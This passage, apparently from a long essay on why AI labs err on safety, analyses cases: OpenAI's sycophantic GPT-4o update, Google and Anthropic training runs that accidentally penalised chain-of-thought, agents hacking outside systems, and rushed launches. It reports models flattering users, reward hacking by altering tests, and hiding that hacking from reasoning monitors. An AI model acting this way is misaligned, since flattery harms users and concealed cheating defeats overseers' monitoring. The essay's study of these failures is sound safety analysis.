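where *p* is the chance of a flaw, *d* is the share of flaws the test catches, *H* is the harm and *c* is the cost of the delay. With the other numbers unchanged, the test stops being worthwhile if the chance of a flaw drops below about 3.1%, if the test catches fewer than half of the flaws, if the harm is under 125, or if the delay costs more than 8.

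Repeating the test also soon stops being worthwhile. After one clean result, the chance that a flaw remains is only about 1%. A second test of the same quality, even one that could catch what the first missed, would save about 1.7 but cost 5. So at some point a lab should stop testing and act.

The 5% is the least certain number, because nobody knows how often a new kind of model has a new kind of flaw. But uncertainty about the risk is a poor reason to skip a test. If the staff think 1% and 9% are equally likely, the average is still 5% and the test is still worth running.

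Tests can also do harm, as Hugging Face found out. If a test has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs 200, its expected cost rises from 5 to 7, and it is only just worth running. If the chance is above 1.5%, the test is no longer worth running.

All this assumes that whoever decides also bears the harm. Suppose half of it falls on outsiders. The test then saves the lab 4 but costs it 5, so a lab that counts only its own losses will skip it, even though testing would leave the lab and outsiders 3 better off in total. With these numbers, the lab will skip the test whenever it bears less than 62.5% of the harm. Outsiders, such as customers who need the new model, can also bear part of the cost of delay, which pushes the lab back towards testing. But where most of the harm falls on others, the lab can be better off staying ignorant, and outsiders can't distinguish that choice from innocent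 ignorance.

Hugging Face was an outsider in this sense, since it had to contain an attack that came from somebody else's experiment. The incident also delayed OpenAI's research and led to a subpoena from the Alabama attorney general's office. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI made such a calculation before July.

### Finding out more, and limiting the damage

Longer testing before release would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late for dangers that arise during development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

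Staged release reduces the harm a flaw can do, whether or not anyone has found it. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first and to more security specialists later. It expected the safeguards to hinder some legitimate work, including the defense of computer systems. Like longer testing, staged release does nothing about models that a company never releases.

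Incident reports let one lab learn from another's accident. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI, and Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's announcement may well have prompted the others to check for similar incidents. Companies still decide how much to disclose. In October Anthropic left out the affected organisations' names, partly because they had asked it to and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses. This is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to check.

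Outside evaluators who work inside the company could do more, because they can look at models and records long before a release. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic found its January incident only because it was preparing records for METR, which is a small piece of evidence that this kind of scrutiny works.

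*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. In the first big report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

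OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company looking at training, evaluations and internal use, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. One of the principles OpenAI set out in September was that a company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, though it keeps the public uninformed for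 longer.

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

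These restrictions could keep an evaluator from catching the kind of problem that arose in the summer. In late May, one team at OpenAI knew the important fact, but the people who later needed it did not. An evaluator who can talk freely to staff and read their messages has a fair chance of learning such a fact, while one who sees only approved people and selected systems may learn no more than the leaders did. Even full access might not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

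## Error in reading known evidence

Apollo worried that companies might give evaluators' findings little weight, and something similar had already happened to OpenAI's own testers. In April 2025, some of them felt that a new version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its test results looked good. Merton would have classed this as error, because the decision-makers had the evidence and misread it.

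### Merton's four points of entry

Merton thought people could make errors at any stage of an action. A ship's captain, for example, can misjudge how deep a channel is now (appraisal). He can know the depth but expect the tide to rise when it is about to fall (inference). He can get both right and still choose the shallow route (choice), or he can order the deep route and have the helmsman turn the wrong way (execution). A better depth gauge would help with the first mistake but not the last.

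Merton described two common forms of error. One is habit, which is hard to give up because the familiar procedure usually works. The other is attending to only some of the facts that will affect the result. This ranges from neglecting to examine the situation thoroughly to refusing outright to consider part of it. Merton also mentioned wishful thinking, in which feelings distort people's view of the situation and its likely outcome.

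Error is hard to separate from ignorance because nobody ever has all the evidence. One test is to imagine giving a careful outsider the deciders' file on the day of the decision. If the outsider would have reached a different conclusion from it, the deciders made an error. The outsider must not know the outcome, because of the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

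OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and gave ChatGPT's weekly users as 500 million. A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

The problem began in training, where OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the data are useful, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together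 they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. The honest answer gets the higher total as long as approval carries less than 40% of the weight. Now suppose three separate changes each move 15% of the weight to approval. Staff who test any one change alone find that the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.88 to 0.63. With all three in place, approval carries 45% of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.64.

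It is an error of inference to expect changes that are good separately to be good together. Testing the combined model could have caught the error, and OpenAI did test it before launch. Staff first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. They then ran an A/B test, in which they gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

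The A/B test was a poor check on this model because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. If the model had learned to flatter users, the flattery that made it a problem would also help it do well on the test. Taking the result as a sign that the model was behaving well was an error of appraisal.

None of the tests that OpenAI ran before a launch measured sycophancy, so nobody knew how sycophantic the new model was. But OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, researchers at the company were studying related problems, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. They knew about the danger and could have known that they were not measuring it. The omission was therefore also an error of appraisal, of the kind Merton called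 simple neglect, although it looks like ignorance.

OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model before launch, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update, and a week later it called that decision "the wrong call".

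That was an error of choice, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, wrote that the biggest miss was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. But the choice followed from the earlier misjudgement. The tests did not measure what the testers had noticed, just as blood tests do not show a broken arm, so the results did not conflict with the testers' unease. OpenAI treated the results as strong evidence for launching and the unease as weak evidence against it. If its managers had seen that the unease was their only evidence on the question, they would have found it harder to dismiss.

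Habit probably contributed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since its May 2024 release, and it expected this one to be so subtle that it did not announce it. Meanwhile, more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than OpenAI had seen a year earlier. Flattery may do far more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone fixing a spreadsheet, so a review that was good enough for spreadsheet work was no longer good enough once personal advice became a common use.

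OpenAI executed the update comparatively well, releasing it on schedule and withdrawing it quickly. But the company admitted to communication mistakes, since its release notes gave too little information about what had changed.

### Whether the user metrics were a commercial interest

A less charitable reading is that OpenAI wanted what the A/B test measured. The test tracked usage patterns as well as ratings, and people who enjoy talking to a chatbot use it more, and some of them eventually pay for it. On this reading, the managers saw a more popular product and launched it, which is Merton's third cause rather than an error in reading the evidence.

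Later reporting gives this reading some support. In November 2025 Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in *The New York Times* that the version OpenAI chose had done well in testing partly because users were more likely to come back to it every day. They also reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found it too eager to validate users. That warning is more specific than the one in OpenAI's account. If the decision-makers received it, took it seriously and launched anyway, the flattery was a permitted outcome in de Zwart's sense.

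Other facts point to error. Merton's third cause applies only when people want an immediate result so much that they don't consider later ones, and by OpenAI's account, managers considered the testers' doubts before deciding. The company also withdrew the update within days. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the update had become an embarrassment by then, but a company that had knowingly chosen flattery for growth would have had some reason to tone it down quietly and keep the rest.

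Commercial interest helps explain why OpenAI collected these measurements and gave them so much weight, but not why the managers treated them as evidence about something they did not measure. A charity with no customers to please could have misread the same chart in the same way, though it might have been quicker to doubt good news. Merton's remark on wishful thinking applies here, because people tend to check a result less carefully when they were hoping for it.

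Error therefore seems the better explanation of the launch itself, with interest making the error more likely. But the account of the managers' deliberations comes from OpenAI, which would much rather be seen as having misread a test than as having traded users' wellbeing for growth. Minutes of the launch meeting could change this conclusion.

### A penalty applied by accident at Google

In the next case, the company made the right choice but failed to carry it out. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a trick. For example, a model asked to fix a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes.

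Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions such a trick may well teach it to cheat without saying so. The penalty falls only on what the model writes, so the model can avoid it either by not cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. During training, the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while features of the answers that usually indicate hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model committed without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng,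 2026).

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen talk of hacking fall by more than half and concluded that training was going well, an error of appraisal made possible by the earlier error of execution.

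Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This is only one comparison between small runs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

Researchers had already published the danger, so ignorance does not explain this case well. In March 2025 OpenAI warned that training a model's reasoning to meet particular criteria, such as not thinking about reward hacking, does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can make the model hide its intent. It recommended against applying strong pressure of this kind to advanced models. That July, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the ability to read a model's reasoning potentially fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions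 might affect it. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, one of the two people who signed Google's announcement, co-wrote that paper. Google's policy was not to penalise reasoning, but its training set-up did so in this run.

Cheng separately observed that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures the ability did not exist yet, so this was a case of ignorance rather than error.

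Anthropic has repeatedly made much the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three incidents ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). With Claude Opus 4, the company seems not to have decided whether to keep the reasoning out of scoring. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the scoring system in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Another error exposed it in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This larger error had already affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but staff missed it when they found the smaller one in Opus 4.6.

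Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, guessed that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. It suggested that someone read 100 random examples of what the scoring system received. At a rate of 8%, there is about a 1 in 4,000 chance that none of the 100 would be faulty. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood estimated that a fairly reliable process would take one person a couple of weeks. It also noted that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on reading the model's reasoning, so the company had less reason to be careful here.

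### Normalisation of deviance

When a company makes the same kind of mistake several times, people often use the phrase "normalization of deviance", which comes from the American sociologist Diane Vaughan. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, an unusually cold morning. A rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of the booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

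Engineers had known for years that the seals were not working as designed. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them at all, but after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, the engineers found that it had. They calculated that the seal could survive considerably more damage, noted that there was a second seal behind it, and formally classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with worse damage, they repeated the analysis, comparing the new damage with what they had already accepted. Each safe return seemed to confirm that they had been right. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A departure from the design that would have alarmed an outsider gradually became normal to the people who worked with it.

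Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers were following procedure and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. She had first suspected that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules. But she found that NASA's own rules allowed the apparent violations she examined, such as formal waivers of launch restrictions.

The night before the Challenger launch is the hardest part of the story for Vaughan's argument, because managers appear to have put a customer ahead of safety. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold. NASA's managers challenged the advice. A senior Thiokol manager then told the head of engineering to "take off his engineering hat" and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. Vaughan's explanation was that NASA expected every technical argument to come with numbers, and the engineers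 did not have good ones. Roger Boisjoly, who opposed the launch, could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Vaughan accepted that schedules and budgets mattered, but thought they did so by shaping what everyone at NASA regarded as normal, so that nobody had to decide to sacrifice safety.

The engineers had stronger evidence of a temperature effect than they realised, because they concentrated on flights with damaged seals. Some of those flights had been in warm weather, which made the pattern unclear. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights without damage. All four of the coldest earlier launches had damaged the seals, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. The engineers had made Merton's second form of error, attending to only part of the relevant evidence.

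Boisjoly and OpenAI's testers in April 2025 had each noticed a real problem they could not measure, and their organisations trusted measurements more than their judgement. But the GPT-4o launch was not a case of normalised deviance. For that, staff would have had to notice the flattery in earlier versions, formally accept it, and judge the next version against the accepted level. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before, but it had no test for it, so staff had no accepted level to compare with.

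Anthropic's repeated mistakes do not fit well either. Staff treated the first technical error as a fault and disclosed it. The larger one continued because nobody had noticed it, so staff could not have got used to it. Redwood complained that Anthropic failed to make its processes more reliable after the first error, which is closer to neglect.

OpenAI's handling of its agents before the attack on Hugging Face comes closest. After both the June alert and the July outage, people saw something irregular, dealt with it and carried on. But this took place over weeks, and those who responded to the outage did not know what another team had seen in May. Another of Vaughan's terms, structural secrecy, describes that summer better. It refers to the way an organisation's division of labour keeps people from seeing the whole of a problem.

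No lab's public record shows the full pattern that Vaughan found. The pattern would be hard to find even if it existed, because each step looks like an ordinary technical decision and produces no scandal. Vaughan could work from the evidence that a presidential commission had collected, including years of engineering reviews, but AI companies have published nothing comparable.

### Letting testers' doubts block a launch

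After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. If necessary, it would rely on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress.

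The downside of such a rule depends on how often the testers are wrong. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem that the tests do not measure, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of those updates and 15% of the sound ones. When testers feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it has a serious problem rises from 10% to about 31%. Good test scores do not lower that chance, because the tests do not measure the problem.

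With these numbers, a company that always listened to its testers would delay about two sound updates for every bad one it stopped. This rule is worth following if a bad launch does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a delay. At five updates a year, it would cause roughly one delay a year, which seems a small burden for a product with 500 million weekly users.

The numbers would change once the rule was in force. If a vague doubt can hold up a launch, testers may come under pressure, as Thiokol's engineers did, to keep their doubts to themselves. A company could reduce that pressure by having testers write down their impressions before they see the test results, and by requiring anyone who overrules them to give reasons in writing. These written accounts would also leave a dated record, which is missing for April 2025.

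### Post-mortems and pre-mortems

Willison likened OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update to a good post-mortem, the review of a failure that software companies often publish after an outage. He had found the first account "relatively thin". In it, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback, and a reader could have concluded that the company only needed to adjust its training. In the second, OpenAI disclosed that testers had raised doubts and that it had no test for sycophancy. Other companies could check their own procedures for similar problems.

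Experiments suggest that reviews of this kind help the people who take part. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples, with 2,136 participants, to compare people who held structured debriefs after a task with people who did not. Debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. The effect was 0.67 standard deviations, so a typical debriefed team or individual did better than about three-quarters of those without a debrief. Much of this research concerns people who soon do a similar task again, such as trainees in a simulator. A lab releases a different model each time, so the benefit may be smaller.

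In a pre-mortem, held before a decision is made, a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly, and each member writes down reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. People who would otherwise hesitate to criticise the plan can do so without seeming disloyal, because the exercise requires criticism.

A 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington compared the explanations people gave for an event when they were told that it had definitely happened and when they were told only that it might. Certainty led to longer explanations with more concrete reasons. Nobody checked whether the reasons were correct, so the experiment is not evidence that people became better at predicting anything. Klein cited it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 to claim that pre-mortems make people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes,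 and supporters of pre-mortems often make the same claim.

A later experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the method more directly by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in the ordinary way or listed its pros and cons. The loss of confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, as planners often do, but it would be a drawback if the plan was sound. The experiment did not test whether the pre-mortem led to better decisions.

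A pre-mortem might well have helped OpenAI in April 2025. Staff had already been discussing sycophancy, so someone asked to imagine that the update had failed and explain why could easily have named it. The obvious next step was to ask which test covered sycophancy, and none did. A pre-mortem would have done little for Google or Anthropic, whose staff already knew not to apply penalties to a model's reasoning. They needed an automatic check, such as Redwood's suggestion to alter the reasoning in a sample of training episodes and see whether the score changed.

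### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI has kept at least part of its promise. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results from a sycophancy test, on which sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI had also started scoring answers for sycophancy during training, which addresses the cause of the problem as well as the earlier lack of a test.

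OpenAI faced a harder test about a week later, when users complained that GPT-5 was too cold. It made the model warmer, the same kind of change that had gone wrong in April. This time it measured sycophancy before making the change, and it said its internal tests showed no increase.

These results concern a problem OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI had also promised, more broadly, to act on testers' doubts about problems it had no test for, and a lower sycophancy score is not evidence that it has kept this promise. Better evidence would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because its testers were uneasy, even though all the metrics were good.

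## Immediate interests and release dates

When OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update in April 2025, its managers had heard the testers' doubts but trusted the test results instead. In other launches, safety staff asked for more time or warned that a product was not ready, and managers kept a release date they had chosen with a rival or an investor in mind. If Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" operates at AI labs, it should show up in these launches.

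### How an interest shuts out later consequences

Merton's phrase covers only cases in which someone wants an immediate result so much that they don't consider any others. The interest can be anything from a bodily need to a cultural value, though money is the most familiar example.

Merton also saw that people who want a result have good reason to study the situation and choose the best means, as economists expect them to. But he wrote that intense interest often prevents this study, because strong desire biases judgement. He thought it as wrong to assume that interested people always calculate as to assume that they never do. An action can also be rational for the immediate goal but irrational for the person's life as a whole, because it damages other things the person values but is not thinking about.

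How managers respond when the facts change can help an outsider judge whether they ignored a harm or knowingly permitted it, if no record shows which. In the earlier example, an extra test prevented 8 units of expected harm and the delay caused a loss of 5. Suppose a rival's event next week raises that loss to 20. Managers who weigh the harm against the loss will skip the test, and so will managers who can think only about the event. If the possible harm were ten times larger, so that the test would prevent 80 units, the first group would delay the launch and the second would still go ahead. A company's willingness to postpone a release when the danger is greater is therefore some evidence that its managers weigh the harm.

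### Google's hurried announcement of Bard

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 alarmed Google, which had been slow to offer the public a chatbot. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, reports that senior leaders declared a "code red" that December and became more willing to take risks.

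On Monday 6 February 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a chatbot called Bard, just before Microsoft held an event to show ChatGPT's technology working in its Bing search engine. By Wednesday people had noticed that Bard gave a wrong answer in Google's promotional video. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that day, as Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. On an internal forum, employees called the announcement "rushed, botched, and un-Googley", according to Computing's *Google employees criticise Sundar Pichai over bungled launch of Bard*.

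The announcement fits Merton's definition well. Google wanted to show investors and the press that it could match Microsoft, so it had a strong reason to check the answers in its advertisement, which would have taken a few minutes with a search engine. There is no published evidence that anyone weighed the risk of a wrong answer and accepted it. But a company in no hurry could have made the same mistake. A correct answer also might not have prevented the fall in the share price, because investors were disappointed by a company event that day and feared that Google was falling behind.

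Google opened Bard to the public in March, although employees who had tried the chatbot had reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could kill. One wrote "please do not launch" in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. The previous December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, had told colleagues that child safety still required a perfect score but that 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness. In March, members of her team judged that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

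Bloomberg's sources said that Gennai overruled this evaluation. She replied that she had added to its list of risks and passed the evaluation to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* reports that she also argued that Bard was a preview and that demos did not usually go through every review step, and that an anonymous Google source crudely rejected this argument. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

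If Gennai's account is right, the people who approved the launch had a list of the possible harms. Google's leaders had also worked out in December that the public might forgive the faults of a product called an "experiment". They therefore foresaw that Bard might give bad answers and permitted it. Bloomberg did not report that anyone was harmed by following those answers. The leaders may have judged the risk correctly or been lucky.

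### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI's leaders knew that Google planned to present new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May 2024. They scheduled the release of the first GPT-4o for 13 May. Kahn, Goldman and Hays reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (2024) that the company gave its teams nine days for safety assessments and that people worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. A Washington Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, said that the main tests took a single week and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

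Safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches at their request, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she told them the date could not be changed.

OpenAI's managers had considered what to do if the tests went badly. A member of the company's preparedness team told the Post that he had raised the tight schedule with Murati and other leaders in April. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested. The team then rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. People who had ignored later consequences entirely would not have made these preparations.

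But both versions of the plan kept the launch date. The managers were prepared to change the model, but their fallback could help only if testers found the problem within a week. Immediate interest seems to have narrowed the options OpenAI considered without preventing thought altogether. The hurried testing was a permitted outcome, because the managers knew about it in advance, heard the objections and went ahead.

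The tests were not quite complete at launch, though the safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe. A source told Kahn and colleagues that a researcher later found the model might pose a "high" risk for persuasion, its ability to change people's views or get them to do things. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release only models rated "medium" or below. The company replied that a flaw in the later tests had caused the higher scores. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rates persuasion as borderline medium, but it is dated 8 August, nearly three months after the launch. External testers started in early March and continued after the launch, until late June.

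OpenAI said that only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. A spokesperson told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The preparedness team member thought a week had been enough for the tests, though he recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

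Lawyers have since tried to connect the hurry with deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleged in 2025 that Altman had moved up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a mother alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and that this helped cause the death of her daughter Alice in July 2025.

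The press reports support the claim about the deadline much better than the claim that the deadline caused these deaths. The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week were for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Several more weeks of those tests would probably not have shown how the chatbot would behave in months of intimate conversation with someone in distress. Carrier's lawyers also write that ChatGPT kept responding appropriately to Alice throughout 2024, and they blame later updates for the change.

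OpenAI launched another model, o1, in September 2024 without a rival's conference to beat. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman had pushed to release it almost as soon as training ended, largely to show investors that OpenAI still led the field. The company was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion. Many of Murati's teams thought o1 was not ready, and some staff thought it was not safe enough, but leaders overruled them. Staff were still refining the model weeks after the launch, although OpenAI normally finishes that work before a release. OpenAI responded with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who said that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations". Much of this account rests on one anonymous source, but if it is right, the need to raise money can determine a release date as much as competition can.

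### Shorter testing in 2025 and 2026

Less than a year after OpenAI promised more time, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut testing from months to days. The report drew on eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the new o3 model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should have become more cautious as its models improved.

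Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also cited automated tests and tests on near-final versions of its models. When the publication Obsolete asked about the report a week later, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework.

The number of days is a crude measure of testing, because automated tests can do in an hour what once took people weeks. Suppose testers have a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in each week of work, which gives them about a 94% chance over 26 weeks. If automation makes them five times as fast, they have about a 41% chance of finding it in one week. They would have to work 26 times as fast for one week to match the original 26. Some kinds of testing may have sped up that much, but people also have to think of what to test for, which is harder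 to automate. One person who tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Competitive pressure continued in December 2025, when Altman sent his own "code red" memo after Google's Gemini 3 won wide praise, as TechBriefly (2026) reported. Google's leaders had declared a code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, acknowledged that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles "have come down greatly", according to Gizmodo. Chen gave this as a reason the demands on safety kept growing, so OpenAI's leaders clearly know that speed makes safety work harder.

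OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at about that time. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, by aidatumpoint, recounts that Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at the company, noted publicly that the model could show "concerning forms of misaligned behaviors" when it worked on code as an agent. If staff knew about these behaviors before the launch, OpenAI permitted them. If staff learned about them afterwards, the cause was ignorance, and the short release cycle may have contributed to that ignorance.

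### A stock market listing as a source of pressure

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, a week after Anthropic did the same. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) put both companies' valuations at around $1 trillion and noted that they would compete for a limited pool of investors' money. OpenAI was also losing more than it earned, according to Fortune (2026). PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026), a research note for investors, argued that the first lab to list would set the standard by which the market valued the others, and that waiting could therefore hurt OpenAI badly.

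A company preparing to list has an interest in impressive launches, and once listed it has to report results every quarter. But no published evidence connects the filing with the date of any release. The account of o1 remains the best evidence that investors influence OpenAI's release timing.

On 11 September Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He told *Fortune* that, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He also denied that the company felt any pressure, and argued that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that do not obviously benefit its shareholders (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

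Safety may be only part of the reason. In June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *The New York Times* reported that the company was leaning towards 2027. A major consideration then was SpaceX's listing, after which the shares jumped and then quickly fell. Markets were still unsettled in September. OpenAI already had financial reasons to wait, so it gave up little by citing safety as well.

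### Launches that waited

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, after more than six months of testing and adjustment. No other company had a comparable model publicly available, so OpenAI had little to lose by waiting. Even so, some people were using GPT-4 before its release, because Microsoft's new Bing had been running on it since February.

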